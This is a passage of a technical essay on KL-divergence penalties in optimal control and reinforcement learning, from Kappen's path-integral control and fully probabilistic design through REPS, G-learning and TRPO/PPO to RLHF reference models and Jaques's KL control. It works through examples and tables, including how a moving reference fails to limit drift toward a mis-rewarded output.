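Kappen's two stated aims were efficient computation and understanding how noise affects optimal control. In his best-known example, a drunken spider can walk home over a narrow bridge or around a lake. The bridge is shorter, so a sober spider should take it. In the simulation, the bridge is 0.2 units wide and takes 4 units of time to cross. At the higher of two noise levels, random swaying over that time has a standard deviation of about 0.63 units, so the spider would almost certainly fall in, and the best plan is to go around.

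Noise also affects when to decide. Kappen considered a particle approaching a wall with two narrow openings, at x = 1 and x = −1. With T units of time left before the wall, the optimal control is

u = [tanh(x/(σ²T)) − x] / T

For σ² = 1 and a particle at x = 0.5, the control at T = 2 is about −0.13, which steers the particle away from the nearer opening and towards the midpoint between the two. At T = 0.5, it is about +0.52, towards the nearer opening. The switch comes at T = 1/σ². Before then, steering towards one opening would probably waste effort, since the noise may carry the particle to the other. A controller that ignored the noise would head for the nearer opening from the start.

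### When few paths carry the weight

In another of Kappen's experiments, paths last two time units and meet the wall halfway through. The wall has openings from −6 to −4 and from 6 to 8. The end cost is ½x², σ² is 1 and R is 0.1, so β is also 0.1. On average, only about three of 100,000 uncontrolled paths that start at x = 0 get through. They come out near x = −4, and a path that ended there would have a weight of exp(−80). Kappen's estimates of the cost-to-go, which used 100,000 paths per starting point, were wrong by up to about 6.

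The size of the KL penalty indicates how bad this problem will be. If a task has zero cost on success and infinite cost on failure, and an uncontrolled path succeeds with probability p, then the optimally controlled paths have the same distribution as the uncontrolled paths that succeed. Their KL divergence from the passive dynamics is log(1/p), and it takes 1/p simulated uncontrolled paths, on average, to get one success. A task with a KL divergence of 10 nats therefore needs about 22,000 paths per success, and one with 20 nats needs nearly 500 million.

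Kappen's remedy was importance sampling, which simulates paths steered towards plausible solutions and then corrects their weights for the steering. He steered them along the optimal noise-free route through each opening. With only 100 paths per starting point, the largest error fell to about 0.1. But finding good routes is itself a control problem, although in his example he could write them down by hand.

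Roboticists took up the method quickly. Theodorou, Dvijotham and Todorov list planning and variable-stiffness control among the uses of a learning algorithm based on it. A later variant, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), plans over a short horizon and replans after every move. *Optimal Control via Combined Inference and Numerical Optimization* (Layeghi, Tonneau and Mistry, 2021) compares MPPI with a derivative-based method on four simulated tasks, using 20 random seeds. The derivative-based method took 1.8 seconds of computation to balance a pole on a cart, while MPPI took 10. Two tasks involved pushing or turning objects, where contact makes the motion discontinuous. MPPI succeeded in every run of these, and the derivative-based method always failed. On the fourth task, reaching past obstacles, MPPI succeeded in 25 per cent of runs and the derivative-based method in none.

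Their own method succeeded on all four tasks by changing the reference. It adds a second KL penalty for departing from the controls that the derivative-based method proposes. Together, the two penalties act like a single KL penalty with a reference proportional to p^(1−k) c^k, where p is the passive distribution, c is the distribution around the proposed controls, and k sets the weight given to the proposal. A reference can therefore represent a rough solution to stay near, as well as how the system behaves without control.

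### One minimisation over whole paths

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2012), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, brought Kappen's and Todorov's theories together by treating an entire path as a single output. Let q be the distribution over paths under the passive dynamics, p the distribution under control, and S(path) the total state cost. The controller then minimises

KL(p‖q) + E_p[S] = KL(p‖ψ),  where ψ(path) = q(path) exp(−S(path))

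The best p is ψ divided by its sum Z, and the lowest cost is −log Z. This p is the tilted distribution for a single choice, with β = 1 and paths in place of outputs. Todorov had found a KL divergence in the Bellman equation at each time step. Kappen and colleagues obtained the solution without the Bellman equation, and showed that Kappen's 2005 problem is the special case with continuous time and normally distributed noise.

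The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The passive dynamics q act as the prior, exp(−S) as the likelihood, and the optimal p as the posterior. Choosing the next move means computing one marginal probability of that posterior. Statisticians had already developed methods for approximating such marginals when the exact sums are too large to compute, and control theorists could now use them.

Kappen and colleagues tried two of these methods on a block-stacking puzzle. Blocks stand on a ring of locations, and each move carries one block to a neighbouring location. Under the passive dynamics, moves are random. To shift a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a four-location ring, the exact solution first spread the blocks out, one per location, and then rebuilt the tower. With four blocks and six locations, the exact method already needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. Belief propagation,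 a fast approximation, found correct plans on four-location rings but failed to converge on larger ones, while a slower method found a correct plan in every instance they ran. The slower method also handled 40 blocks on eight locations, with about an hour of computation per move. That solution looked right, but the problem was too large to check against an exact answer.

Their other example was a version of the stag hunt, in which a hunter can catch a hare alone but needs a partner to catch a stag. Hunters wander on a grid, a hare is worth 2 and a stag is worth 10 in total. With β = 10, two hunters each went for a hare. With β = 0.1, they met at the stag. For two hunters, the stag is worth 6 more than two hares, and that difference can offset 0.6 nats of departure from random wandering at β = 10 but 60 nats at β = 0.1. Belief propagation gave the same pattern with ten hunters on a grid of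 400 squares. In larger systems, the change from hares to stags was abrupt and came near β = 1.

Kappen and colleagues suggest that this helps explain how cooperation emerges. The evidence for that is weak, because their method computes one plan for all the hunters together, whereas the difficulty in a stag hunt is that no hunter can be sure what the others will do. The example is better evidence that a strong penalty can rule out the best outcome, even when the reward is right, because reaching it takes coordinated behaviour that the reference almost never produces.

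### Fully probabilistic design

In 1996, about a decade before Kappen and Todorov, the Czech control theorist Miroslav Kárný proposed minimising a KL divergence over the behaviour of a controlled system. In his fully probabilistic design, the engineer specifies an ideal distribution for both the commands and the responses in the control loop. The controller then makes the actual distribution as close to the ideal as possible.

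Garrabé and Russo (2022), in *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control*, treat such problems as part of a general framework in which the distribution over commands and states has two kinds of factor. One describes how the system responds to a command, and the designer cannot change it. The other describes how the controller picks commands, and is what the designer chooses. For a single step, the KL divergence from the ideal is smallest when

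c(u) is proportional to c_I(u) exp(−KL(s(·|u)‖s_I(·|u)))

where c and s are the actual distributions of the command and the response, and c_I and s_I are the ideal ones. This is a tilted distribution again, and a command loses probability according to how far its effects fall from the ideal.

For example, the ideal distribution for a thermostat might have the room warm by one degree with probability 0.9. The room warms by that amount with probability 0.8 when the heater is on and 0.1 when it is off, and the engineer has no preference between the two commands. The formula then gives a probability of 0.85 for turning the heater on. This controller chooses only the probability of each command, whereas an LMDP controller would have to set the probability that the room warms.

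Path-integral control is a parallel origin of the same mathematics. Kappen and colleagues' ψ has the same place in the formula as Kárný's ideal, and their discussion of related work does not mention him. The reference serves a different purpose in each, however. Kárný's reference expresses the goal, so the KL divergence is the whole objective and any departure from the reference is failure. In Kappen's problem, the reference is what happens without control, and the controller departs from it whenever the gain is worth the effort.

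### An adversary who distorts the model

Unlike these designs, robust control used the KL divergence to protect against a mistake in the problem itself. Its designers look for a controller that still performs acceptably if their model of the system is wrong. The control theorists Ian Petersen, Matthew James and Paul Dupuis published a version based on relative entropy in 2000, and the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent applied the same idea to decision-makers who distrust their own models.

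Let q be the designer's model and C the cost that a given controller would incur. An imaginary adversary replaces q with a worse distribution p, but pays θ for every nat of distortion. The tilted-distribution formula, with C as the adversary's reward, gives the outcome:

max over p of { E_p[C] − θ KL(p‖q) } = θ log E_q[exp(C/θ)]

The designer picks the controller that minimizes this quantity. With α = 1/θ, it is the risk-averse objective in Dvijotham and Todorov's Rényi family, which they also interpret as a two-player game.

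Suppose that a shortcut costs 0 with probability 0.99 and 10 with probability 0.01, while the safe route always costs 1. Under the model's probabilities, the shortcut costs 0.1 on average. With θ = 5, the adversary raises the probability of the bad outcome to 7 per cent and the adjusted cost is 0.31, so the shortcut is still better. With θ = 2, the adversary raises it to 60 per cent and the adjusted cost is 1.81, so the safe route is better.

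The coefficient θ has the opposite effect from β. A small θ lets the adversary distort the model with little penalty, which makes the designer cautious, whereas a small β lets the controller pursue its reward more freely. In robust control, the penalty also applies to the adversary's distortion rather than to the controller's behavior, so the controller can act in any way, however unusual.

The formula also guarantees that if the true distribution is within d nats of the model, the expected cost is at most θ log E_q[exp(C/θ)] + θd. For the shortcut with θ = 5 and d = 0.1, the bound is 0.81, so a designer who trusts the model to within 0.1 nats can take the shortcut.

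### From a wrong model to a wrong reward

Robust control takes the cost C as known and doubts the model. Someone who uses a KL penalty to guard against a flawed reward has the opposite worry. Yet the same inequality covers that case. Let r be the reward used in optimisation and Δ(y) the amount by which it overstates the true value of output y. For any policy P and reference Q,

true expected reward ≥ { E_P[r] − β KL(P‖Q) } − β log E_Q[exp(Δ/β)]

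The part in braces is the ordinary penalised objective. The last term, which allows for error, depends on the reference and the errors but not on the policy. So maximising the penalised objective also maximises a guaranteed minimum for the policy's true reward, even if the designer only wanted to save effort.

How useful the guarantee is depends on the errors. In the earlier example with three outputs, Δ is zero for A and B, but it is 4 for C, which had a reward of 3 and a true value of −1.

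| β | Penalised objective at the optimum | Allowance for error | Guaranteed minimum | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.43 | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.71 | −0.85 | −0.60 |

At β = 10 the guarantee is almost exact, and the guaranteed reward is no lower than the reference's. At β = 0.5 the guarantee still holds, but the guaranteed result is bad. The allowance cannot exceed the largest error, but it stays small only if large errors are rare enough under the reference. The smaller β is, the rarer they must be. An error of 4 must have a probability well below 1.8 per cent at β = 1, and well below 0.03 per cent at β = 0.5. To use the guarantee, a designer would have to know roughly how wrong the reward is on outputs that the reference seldom produces, where there is the least evidence.

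## KL terms in reinforcement learning: step size, noisy estimates and the cost of information

Ordinary reinforcement learning also suffers from a shortage of evidence about rare outputs, because an agent estimates how good its actions are from experience and has the least experience of those it seldom takes. From 2010 onward, several groups added KL terms to their learning algorithms, mostly to cope with errors in these estimates. They measured the divergence from a policy, whereas Todorov and Kappen had measured it from the passive dynamics.

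### From passive dynamics to a reference policy

Suppose that an agent in state s picks action a with probability π(a|s), and the world then picks the next state. Let ρ be a reference policy. The probability of a whole path is a product of the agent's choices and the world's responses. The world's responses have the same probabilities under π and ρ, so they cancel, and the KL divergence between the two path distributions is

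E_π[ Σ_t log( π(a_t|s_t) / ρ(a_t|s_t) ) ]

The penalty therefore applies only to what the agent controls. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, give a reason to prefer this approach. Unlike an LMDP, a penalty on the policy does not assume that the controller can set transition probabilities directly. For example, a state might start at 0 and move by the command plus normal noise of variance 1, with an end cost of ½x². At β = 1 the tilted distribution has a variance of ½, but no command can reduce the noise variance.

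The change has a price. With a reference policy ρ and action costs c(s, a), the optimal cost-to-go satisfies

v(s) = −β log Σ_a ρ(a|s) exp( −[c(s,a) + Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)] / β )

The average over next states is now inside the exponential, so the equation is linear in exp(−v/β) only if each action has one possible next state. Todorov's reason for choosing the KL divergence therefore no longer applies in general, and researchers who kept the divergence had other reasons.

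### Staying close to the data

Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, wanted to limit how much an agent forgets when it improves. Their method, REPS, maximises the expected reward subject to

KL(p_π‖q) ≤ ε

where q is the distribution of states and actions in the data and p_π is the distribution that the new policy would generate. When the data come from the previous policy, the solution is

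π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) exp(δ(s,a)/η)

Here δ(s,a) is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, minus the estimated value of the current one. It measures how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. The update is an exponential tilt of the old policy, and η plays the role of β, but the designer chooses ε and the algorithm finds the η that keeps the update within that limit.

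In the earlier example with three outputs, a limit of 0.33 nats would give η = 1. If every reward doubled, η would double and the new policy would be the same. Limiting the divergence therefore avoids the dependence on reward units that makes a fixed β hard to interpret.

Peters and colleagues use the limit to avoid two problems that come from having too little data. First, if an update makes the agent always take the best action seen so far, it removes most exploration, and the agent may settle early on a poor policy. Second, choosing a policy purely by its estimated return favours policies that avoid any state where the agent happens to have tried only bad actions, a problem known as optimisation bias.

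REPS beat two policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy in small steps along the slope of its estimated reward, on three small test problems averaged over 150 runs. In a table-tennis simulation, it learned to select among ready-made strokes. Starting from a success rate of about 24 per cent, it could settle quickly at about 39 per cent, but with a better initial policy it reached up to 59 per cent. So the KL limit did not prevent early convergence, and the result still depended heavily on the initial policy.

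### The previous policy as a prior

Rawlik and colleagues arrived at a similar update from the theory of inference. Starting from any policy π_0 that gives every action some probability, their method repeatedly solves

π_{n+1} = the policy that minimises E_π[total cost] + β KL(π‖π_n)

with the divergence taken over whole paths. The old policy π_n pays no penalty, so π_{n+1} can win only if its expected cost is lower by at least β times the divergence. Each update that changes the policy therefore improves it.

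Rawlik and colleagues used the penalty as a computational device. They first rewrote the ordinary control problem as a KL minimisation over deterministic policies, which is as hard as the original. Allowing random policies gives each step a closed-form solution, but to a different problem. Repeating the step leads back to the original optimum. They prove that after N updates the average cost exceeds that of any comparison policy by at most β/N times that policy's KL divergence from the starting policy, π_0. If the best policy is 4.61 nats from π_0 and β = 1, the excess after 100 updates is at most about 0.05. As they intended, the starting policy's influence fades with repeated updates.

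Ψ-learning is the version for an agent that learns from samples. It stores a number Ψ(s,a) for each state and action and, after paying cost c and moving to state s′, applies

Ψ(s,a) ← Ψ(s,a) + α[ −c/β + γΨ̄(s′) − Ψ̄(s) ],  where Ψ̄(s) = log Σ_a exp Ψ(s,a)

Here α is a learning rate and γ discounts future costs. The policy is exp(Ψ − Ψ̄). Because Ψ already includes the logarithm of the previous policy, the algorithm doesn't need to store that policy separately. In an earlier report on the method, *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar, 2010), the values of inferior actions go to minus infinity, so their probabilities go to zero. The report acknowledges that Kappen's group had independently developed a closely related algorithm, dynamic policy programming.

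### A fixed prior against the winner's curse

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) kept the reference fixed. It addressed a known fault in Q-learning. Q-learning's early estimates are noisy, so the minimum it takes over them is often too low by chance. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is likely to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

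Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 1, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The smaller of the two estimates is 0 three times out of four, so its average is 0.5. Q-learning would pass this underestimate on to earlier states.

Their algorithm, G-learning, minimises the expected discounted sum of

c_t + β log( π(a_t|s_t) / ρ(a_t|s_t) )

where ρ is a simple prior policy, such as choosing uniformly at random. (The paper writes β for what is 1/β here.) Its update replaces the minimum with a soft one:

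G(s,a) ← (1 − α) G(s,a) + α[ c − γβ log Σ_a′ ρ(a′|s′) exp(−G(s′,a′)/β) ]

In the two-action example, the soft minimum at β = 1 averages 0.78, which removes more than half of the error. A very large β would remove all of it by averaging the two estimates. But if the actions truly cost 1 and 3, that average would be about 2, while the better action costs 1. Fox and colleagues show that some intermediate β always makes the update unbiased, although the agent cannot know its value. In practice they shrink β in proportion to 1/t, so G-learning starts close to the prior and ends as ordinary Q-learning.

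They tested G-learning on three versions of an 8 × 8 grid with random slips. Two versions also had noisy costs, and in both, G-learning beat five alternatives, including Ψ-learning, over 100 runs. It had some advantage because they had used five preliminary runs in each setting to choose how fast β should shrink. Even an algorithm that always updated towards the uniform policy beat Q-learning at first, which suggests how harmful early commitment was.

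In another test, the agent walked beside a cliff. Close to the edge it has to rule out one of its four moves, which adds log(4/3), or about 0.29 nats, to the KL term at every step. Further away, random moves do little harm. G-learning therefore kept the agent away from the edge early in training, and the agent fell less often than it did with Q-learning.

This is the early reason for a KL term that comes closest to guarding against a flawed reward, since in both cases optimisation favours options that look too good because of errors. But the noise in G-learning shrinks as data accumulate, so the penalty can shrink too. An error in the reward itself would remain however long the agent trained, and removing the penalty would expose the agent to it.

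Fox and colleagues advise building everything one knows about the task into the prior, and nothing more, because a wrong prior can slow learning. Later researchers adapted both Ψ-learning and G-learning to sequence models, using a pretrained network as the prior.

### Divergence as the cost of information

Fox and colleagues call the logarithm of π/ρ an "information cost". The term belongs to a line of work that treats the penalty as representing a real limit on the agent. In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* (2011), Naftali Tishby and Daniel Polani added the information needed for future decisions to the Bellman equation alongside the reward. In *Thermodynamics as a Theory of Decision-Making with Information-Processing Costs* (2013), Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun described a decision-maker who starts with habitual choice probabilities and is penalized for changing them.

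If an agent's reference policy gives eight options equal probability, a policy that always chooses one of them has a KL divergence from the reference of log 8, which is 2.08 nats or three bits. If the reference already gives that option a probability of 0.9, the divergence is only 0.11 nats. When the reference is the agent's own average behaviour across states, the expected divergence equals the mutual information between state and action, which measures how much the agent's choices depend on what it observes. This is zero for an agent that behaves the same way in every state.

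On this view, the tilted distribution describes the best behaviour of an agent with limited capacity, and β measures how much reward a unit of that capacity is worth. There is no reason to remove the penalty as training continues, unless thinking comes to require fewer resources. Applying this view to real minds or machines requires evidence that they use more resources as the divergence grows, which the algebra can't provide.

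A uniform reference gives maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. With m actions,

KL(π‖uniform) = log m − H(π)

where H(π), the entropy, measures how random the policy is. Penalising the divergence is then the same as paying a bonus of β per nat of entropy, apart from a charge of β log m per step. This charge changes nothing if every episode has the same length, but it rewards shorter episodes if the agent can end them early. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) treats maximum-entropy learning and KL control as having the same basic framework and objective. Practitioners often use an entropy bonus to keep an agent exploring. A uniform reference suits that purpose, but it contains no knowledge of which actions are sensible.

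### Limiting the size of an update

Training a neural network raises another problem, which is how far to move after each batch of data. Methods that improve a policy commonly use the advantage A(s,a), the amount by which an action beats the current policy's average in that state. The surrogate objective is the average of

[π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)] A(s,a)

over states and actions from the old policy. It predicts how well the new policy will do, but it assumes that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one. The prediction gets worse as the policies move apart.

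Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, bound the error. The new policy's performance is at least the surrogate's prediction minus

C × max over s of KL(π_old‖π_new),  with C = 4Mγ/(1 − γ)²

where M is the largest advantage in absolute value. Maximising this lower bound guarantees that no update makes the policy worse. But for γ = 0.99 and M = 1, C is 39,600. A change of just 0.001 nats would have to raise the predicted performance by about 40 to be worth making, so the steps would be tiny.

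Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead maximises the surrogate while keeping the average divergence below a limit δ. This limit defines the trust region, where they expect the surrogate to be reliable. They call replacing the maximum with an average a heuristic, but *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a worst-case guarantee for limits on an average divergence. TRPO puts the old policy first in the divergence, the reverse of the usual order in RLHF. According to *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), the original guarantee holds in either direction.

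*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler substitute designed to let an agent safely take several optimisation steps on the same batch. Its main version has no KL term and instead clips the ratio π_new/π_old at 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For example, if ε = 0.2 and an action had a probability of 0.10 under the old policy, the objective stops improving once that probability rises above 0.12 when the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 when it is negative.

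PPO's other version subtracts β KL(π_old‖π_new) from the objective and adjusts β after each update, doubling it if the divergence was more than 1.5 times a target and halving it if the divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5. Schulman and colleagues compared the options on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

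| Restraint on the update | Best average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0.72 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | 0.74 |
| Clipping | 0.82 |

The negative score comes largely from one task, on which unrestrained training did far worse than acting at random. Some restraint clearly helped, but the differences between the restraints were much smaller. All of them are meant to limit errors from an outdated surrogate, and none corrects for errors in the reward itself.

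### Why small steps can add up to a large change

In REPS, Ψ-learning, TRPO and PPO, the reference moves. After each update the new policy becomes the point from which the next update measures its divergence. Suppose that the reward r is fixed and that each update finds the exact optimum with coefficient β. Then

π_1 ∝ π_0 exp(r/β),  π_2 ∝ π_1 exp(r/β) ∝ π_0 exp(2r/β),  and π_n ∝ π_0 exp(nr/β)

So n updates with coefficient β have the same result as one update with coefficient β/n. If the coefficient varies between updates, as in REPS, the reciprocal of the equivalent single coefficient is the sum of the individual reciprocals.

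This example reuses the three outputs A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The last column of the table again uses −1 as C's true value, on the assumption that its reward of 3 is an error. Every update uses β = 10.

| Reference and number of updates | Equivalent single β | Probability of C | KL from the first policy (nats) | True expected reward |
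|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, any number | 10 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.085 |
| Moving, 1 | 10 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.085 |
| Moving, 10 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Moving, 20 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 2.84 | −0.60 |
| Moving, 100 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 4.61 | −1.00 |

Each update in this sequence moves the policy by less than 0.01 nats. The divergences of the first 20 updates sum to less than 0.2 nats, yet the policy ends up 2.84 nats from where it started, because the KL divergences between successive policies do not add up to the divergence between the first and the last. A moving reference therefore does not limit the total divergence from the starting policy. The policy keeps moving towards the output with the highest reward, and the final divergence depends only on how rare that output was at the start.

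With many steps or inexact updates, the identity holds only approximately, because the advantages change with the policy. A moving reference multiplies every past estimate into the policy, so an early error persists until later updates outweigh it, although independent errors partly cancel. G-learning keeps its reference fixed and rebuilds its policy from the original prior and the latest estimates. Fox and colleagues claim this as one of its advantages over Ψ-learning.

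An algorithm can use both kinds of reference at once. If each update maximises

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_0) − λ KL(π‖π_n)

then every policy in the sequence has the form π_n ∝ π_0 exp(k_n r), with k_0 = 0 and

k_{n+1} = (1 + λk_n) / (β + λ)

For any positive λ, k_n approaches 1/β, so the fixed reference determines where the policy ends up and the moving reference determines how quickly it gets there. With β = 10 and λ = 90, k_n covers 88 per cent of the distance to the optimum in 20 updates and never goes past it.

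### Two restraints in RLHF

RLHF with PPO usually combines a fixed reference with a moving one. As *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, many implementations build the fixed penalty into the reward. For each token, the unit of text that a model produces, training uses

r_t − β log( π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) )

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before RLHF. PPO then computes advantages from these adjusted rewards and clips the ratio π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that wrote the current batch of replies. At the start of training, π_ref and π_old are normally the same model, and they separate as training continues. *OR Else* (2026) distinguishes their purposes: π_ref anchors the model to its starting point, while π_old defines the local comparison for an update. It also notes that clipping does not by itself enforce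 TRPO's limit on the divergence. Clipping removes one sample's incentive to push a probability further, but updates driven by other samples can still move it.

The two are easy to confuse because "trust region" is used for both. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the penalty against π_ref "the trust region of RLHF" and then introduces PPO's clipping separately. Zhao also describes the reference penalty as a trust region. The name is fair in one sense, because the penalty is equivalent, for a suitable coefficient, to a limit on the divergence from the reference model, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. But that region stays centred on the reference model throughout training, while TRPO's region moves with every update.

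*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) argues that the usual combination is too restrictive because it confines each update to the overlap of two trust regions. This is somewhat overstated, since neither a penalty nor clipping sets a hard boundary. The paper instead puts KL penalties against both policies into the objective. On a helpfulness task, replies from standard PPO beat the starting model's 80.9 per cent of the time. Replies from the double penalty did so 88.4 per cent of the time without clipping and 90.4 per cent with it. A language model judged the replies, so these figures do not directly measure human preference.

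Some recent methods keep only the moving reference. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) measures the divergence from whichever earlier version of the model generated the data, with no separate reference model. This is meant to handle data from out-of-date versions, and the update is the same exponential tilt as in REPS. Such a method limits how far the model moves from the version that generated the data, but it does not hold the model near its starting point. For the same reason, a developer who tightens PPO's clipping to stop a model from exploiting a faulty reward would mainly delay the problem. Limiting the total change requires a fixed reference, a coefficient that does not shrink to zero, or stopping training early.

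## A pretrained model becomes the reference: melodies, molecules and dialogue

In 2016 Natasha Jaques, an intern on Google Brain's Magenta team, took a neural network trained on songs to predict the next note and used reinforcement learning to teach it some rules of composition. To stop the network from losing what it had learned from the songs, she kept a frozen copy and rewarded notes to which the copy gave a high probability. Earlier researchers had used physical dynamics, the previous policy or a simple hand-made distribution as the reference. Jaques's reference was the frozen copy, which had learned patterns in melodies that nobody had written down.

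Magenta's *Tuning Recurrent Networks with Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this first version. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) developed the method further and added an experiment with molecules. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) then used a KL penalty to train chatbots on recorded conversations in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*.

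### The order of events

The 2017 experiments in *Sequence Tutor* fine-tuned pretrained models and involved no dialogue. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, gives a different order. It lists dialogue agents under 2017, citing *Sequence Tutor*, and the fine-tuning of pretrained models under 2020. For 2020 he cites *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a later version of the 2019 dialogue research.

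The mistake is small, but it hides a change in the source of the reward. In 2016 and 2017, the rewards were hand-written rules of music and chemistry. People's reactions became the reward only in 2019, when researchers at OpenAI also adopted the penalty.

In the 2017 paper, Jaques and colleagues call their approach KL control and cite Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik for it. Their work is therefore an exception to Dymetman's remark that the fine-tuning literature "largely rediscovered" the exponential form known in control theory.

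### Why writing one token at a time fits the theory

Todorov's assumption that the controller can set transition probabilities directly holds when each action determines the next state, as it does in writing a sequence. The state is everything written so far, and the action is the next token. If a program has written "the cat" and chooses "sat", the next state is always "the cat sat". The pretrained model's token probabilities replace the passive dynamics. Noise and control are interchangeable too, because only the choice of token is random.

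Jaques and colleagues call the system non-Markovian because the next token depends on all the earlier ones. But they define the state as the whole sequence so far, which makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process with a huge number of states.

Let p(a|s) be the pretrained model's probability of adding token a to the text s, r(s,a) the reward for doing so, and sa the resulting text. The desirability function then satisfies

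z(s) = Σ_a p(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β) z(sa)

with z = 1 once the text is complete. The optimal policy picks token a with probability proportional to its term in the sum.

As a small example, take a model that writes two tokens, each of them a or b with probability 1/2. The sequence "bb" earns a reward of 2, the other three earn nothing, and β is 1. After a first b,

z(b) = ½e² + ½ ≈ 4.19

If the first letter is "a", no reward is possible, so z(a) = 1. The optimal policy therefore writes "b" first with probability 4.19/(4.19 + 1), or 0.81. It then writes "b" again with probability ½e²/4.19, or 0.88. The probability of "bb" is the product of the two, 0.71.

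Tilting whole sequences gives the same answer. Each of the four sequences has a reference probability of 1/4, "bb" gets a factor of e² (about 7.39) and the others a factor of 1, so the probability of "bb" is 7.39/10.39 = 0.71. The first b brings no reward by itself, but its probability rises because z(b) includes the reward that it makes possible. After a first a, no reward is possible, so the policy chooses a or b with equal probability, as the reference does.

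Real models have too many states to solve the equation for each one. Magenta's melody model had 38 choices at each step, which allows about 6 × 10¹⁵ melodies of only ten steps, so Jaques and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the values.

### Pretraining before the penalty

Other researchers had already combined pretraining with reinforcement learning on text. MIXER, a 2015 method by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues, gradually introduced reinforcement learning into the training of a translation model. Its reward was the BLEU score, which measures how much a translation overlaps with human ones. In 2016 Dzmitry Bahdanau, later a co-author of *Sequence Tutor*, and colleagues trained a second network to predict how much each word would contribute to the BLEU score. That year, Jiwei Li and colleagues tuned a dialogue model with hand-written rewards.

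All of them started with pretraining, because reinforcement learning from scratch is very hard when almost every random sequence of words is worthless. But according to Jaques and colleagues, the later training overwrote the pretrained policy. In the two-token example, a policy trained on the reward alone ends up writing "bb" every time, whether b started with a probability of 0.5 or 0.05.

Whether it matters that the model forgets some of what it learned from data depends on the reward. It doesn't matter to someone who wants only a high BLEU score. Jaques and colleagues say that earlier methods assumed a complete specification of the task, whereas they had only a few rules that a decent melody tends to obey. They didn't fully trust the data either, since it can contain biases and a model trained on it may miss high-level structure. They said they aimed to use both the rules and the data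 without treating either as a perfect measure of success.

### One objective, three algorithms

Let τ be a whole sequence, p(τ) its probability under the pretrained model and q(τ) its probability under the model in training. Sequence Tutor maximises

E_q[r(τ)]/c − KL(q‖p)

Multiplying by c turns this into the usual penalised objective, so c is the penalty coefficient β. Written out per token, with π for the new policy, the objective is the expected sum of

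r(s,a)/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s)

The middle term favours tokens to which the pretrained model assigns high probability. The last term, averaged over the policy's choices, is the policy's entropy. Jaques and colleagues valued it because it keeps the samples varied, and a music model is of little use if it always produces the same melody, even a good one.

They tried three ways of training the network:

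1. Q-learning with a log prior adds log p(a|s) to the reward and leaves out the entropy term. The optimal policy is then deterministic, so they converted the learned values back into probabilities afterwards in order to sample from them.
2. Generalised Ψ-learning keeps the entropy term. The network learns Ψ(s,a) by moving it towards r/c + log p(a|s) + γ log Σ_a′ exp Ψ(s′,a′), where γ discounts the future and s′ is the next state. The policy is proportional to exp Ψ.
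3. G-learning splits Ψ into log p + G and has the network learn only G. The policy is proportional to p(a|s) exp G(s,a).

In their original forms, Ψ-learning measured divergence from the previous policy and G-learning measured it from a uniform policy. Here both measure it from the frozen pretrained model, so they are two ways of writing the same solution.

The two-token example shows how much the details matter.

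| Method | b first | b again | "bb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Ψ- or G-learning, no discount | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Ψ- or G-learning, γ = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Q-learning with log prior, no discount | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reward alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Q-learning overshoots the exact optimum because it values a first *b* as if a second *b* always followed, although sampling sometimes produces an *a* instead.

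The discount has the opposite effect. Jaques and colleagues used a heavy one for melodies, γ = 0.5, so a reward ten notes away counted for about a thousandth of its value. The objective they wrote down describes a tilt of whole sequences, but they trained their models to favor near-term rewards.

### Melodies

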